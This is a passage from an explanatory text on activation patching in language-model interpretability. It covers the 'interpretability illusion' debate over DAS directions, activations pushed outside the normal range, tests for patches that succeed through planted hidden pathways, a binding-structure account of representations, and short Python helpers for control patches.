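| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely on average. The "ignored part" of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. The matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. For the residual stream, the researchers instead removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

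As in the two-dimensional example, patching one direction in the MLP has a large effect, patching the whole activation has almost none, and most of the direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output by itself. The residual stream direction's effect doesn't mostly depend on such a part. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a successful patch doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything relevant.

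They considered another explanation, that the MLP contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel out. The data can't exclude this, but they thought it unlikely that many MLPs would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Normal activations vary in directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so even a good direction will usually have a component that the matrix maps to zero. They regard this as a fact about how networks represent information.

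They illustrate the point with a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, but after they remove the part of that direction that the output ignores, patching from an input of 1 to an input of 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives 5 again. The misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after the same treatment. The test can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader warning against relying on the test alone.

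They also object to the experiments. They count changing 4.2% of answers as a failure, since the model gets over 90% of these prompts right and DAS often reaches far higher rates. They add that a fall in logit difference can sound larger than it is. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because three such components together could change the answer.

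The reply is stronger on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may therefore have found a direction that only produces that one answer. This objection doesn't apply to the name-prediction results, where they tested on new names and sentence templates.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main results, in which patching changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues show that changing the output by patching a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. Wu and colleagues add that a direction shouldn't be dismissed just because part of it doesn't affect the output, and that it needs testing on examples it wasn't trained on.

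### Activations outside the normal range

The state (0, 1) in the earlier example is a simple case of a wider problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that combining parts of two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. If normal states fill a circle of radius 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They measured such departures from normal activations for DAS, SAE reconstructions, and patches that add the average difference between two classes.

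A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. It is a problem if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. In one of their examples, a small network assigns a state to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is above zero. The third unit computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is zero for every normal state of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit then has a value of 0.5 and the other two stay at zero. The network answers "A", as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a unit that normal class A inputs never activate.

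Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the intended properties. This worked in a 7-billion-parameter model without reducing accuracy, but they caution that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from normal activations can reveal the bad cases. They planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5 7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so switching them off after a patch showed whether the patch's success depended on them.

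On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest normal activation was worse than guessing at identifying patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46. These patches were often closer to normal activations than genuine successes were, possibly because a planted pathway can change the answer after only a small shift.

Liu and Chen got better results with a test on later layers, in which they restricted each later MLP neuron to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared. The test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but this fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual. Also checking combinations helped in most of these cases, but not all.

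DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when directions were trained in models with planted pathways involving out-of-range neurons, those pathways dominated 81% to 100% of the directions' successes. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary patches relied on out-of-range neurons, and none of the whole-activation patches did. This result is reassuring for whole-activation patching on these tasks, but the test would have missed nearly all pathways that involve only unusual combinations.

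### The structure that patching needs

Patching part of an activation can only work cleanly if the model stores that part in a way that allows it to change separately. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a specific structure. An activation for "the actor will see the student" would be a sum of bindings, one for each pair of a word and its role:

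h = W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + student ⊗ object) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second. Unlike a plain sum of word vectors, this distinguishes the sentence from "the student will see the actor". It also predicts that replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject changes the activation by the same amount whatever the verb and object are:

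change = W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

To test this, they trained an approximation of this form for each layer of OLMo 2 13B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They built patches by adding the predicted change to a real activation instead of running the model on a second prompt. The effects of these patches correlated with those of real patches at above 0.999 across layers and positions.

Adding only the change preserves everything that the approximation misses, just as keeping the error term e does for an SAE. The result is good evidence that these models represent such sentences in separable parts. But the sentences all followed one template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and the researchers specified the roles in advance. Either kind of patch probably has almost no effect at many combinations of layer and position, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

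### Checks for a direction or latent

The functions below work on activations at a single token, which a hook can then insert:

```python
def direction_patch(base, source, v):
    v = v / v.norm()
    return base + ((source - base) @ v) * v

def random_patch(base, patched):
    r = torch.randn_like(base)
    return base + r * (patched - base).norm() / r.norm()

def nearest(x, normal):                # normal: one activation per row
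    return (normal - x).norm(dim=1).min().item()
```

**Patching the whole activation at the same place** helps check the result of patching a direction. If patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, the direction may be acting through a dormant pathway, or signals in the whole activation may be cancelling out. The direction therefore needs more tests before it is rejected. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because no earlier component can send information around it at the patched position.

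**Random-direction controls.** A random v in `direction_patch` is too weak a control because the patch hardly moves the activation. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1/√768, or 4%, of the difference between two activations. `random_patch` instead moves the activation as far as the real patch did. For a latent, other latents active on the same token make a stricter control. For a direction found by DAS, the fairest comparison is another DAS search at a location that shouldn't matter, or in a layer with random weights.

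It helps to measure an activation's **distance from normal activations** and compare it with a baseline from normal activations left out of `normal`. A fixed cutoff can be badly wrong. By default, *reward-lens* (2026), a library for interpreting reward models, flags activations with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. This distance accounts for how much each direction normally varies, but a typical sample from a 768-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about √768, or 28. Given Liu and Chen's results, a small distance shouldn't count as proof that the mechanism is genuine, so it also helps to check whether neurons in later layers leave their normal range.

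The test prompts should include names, facts and sentence templates that were not used to choose the direction or latent. For a latent, it also helps to repeat the test with an SAE trained from a different random seed.
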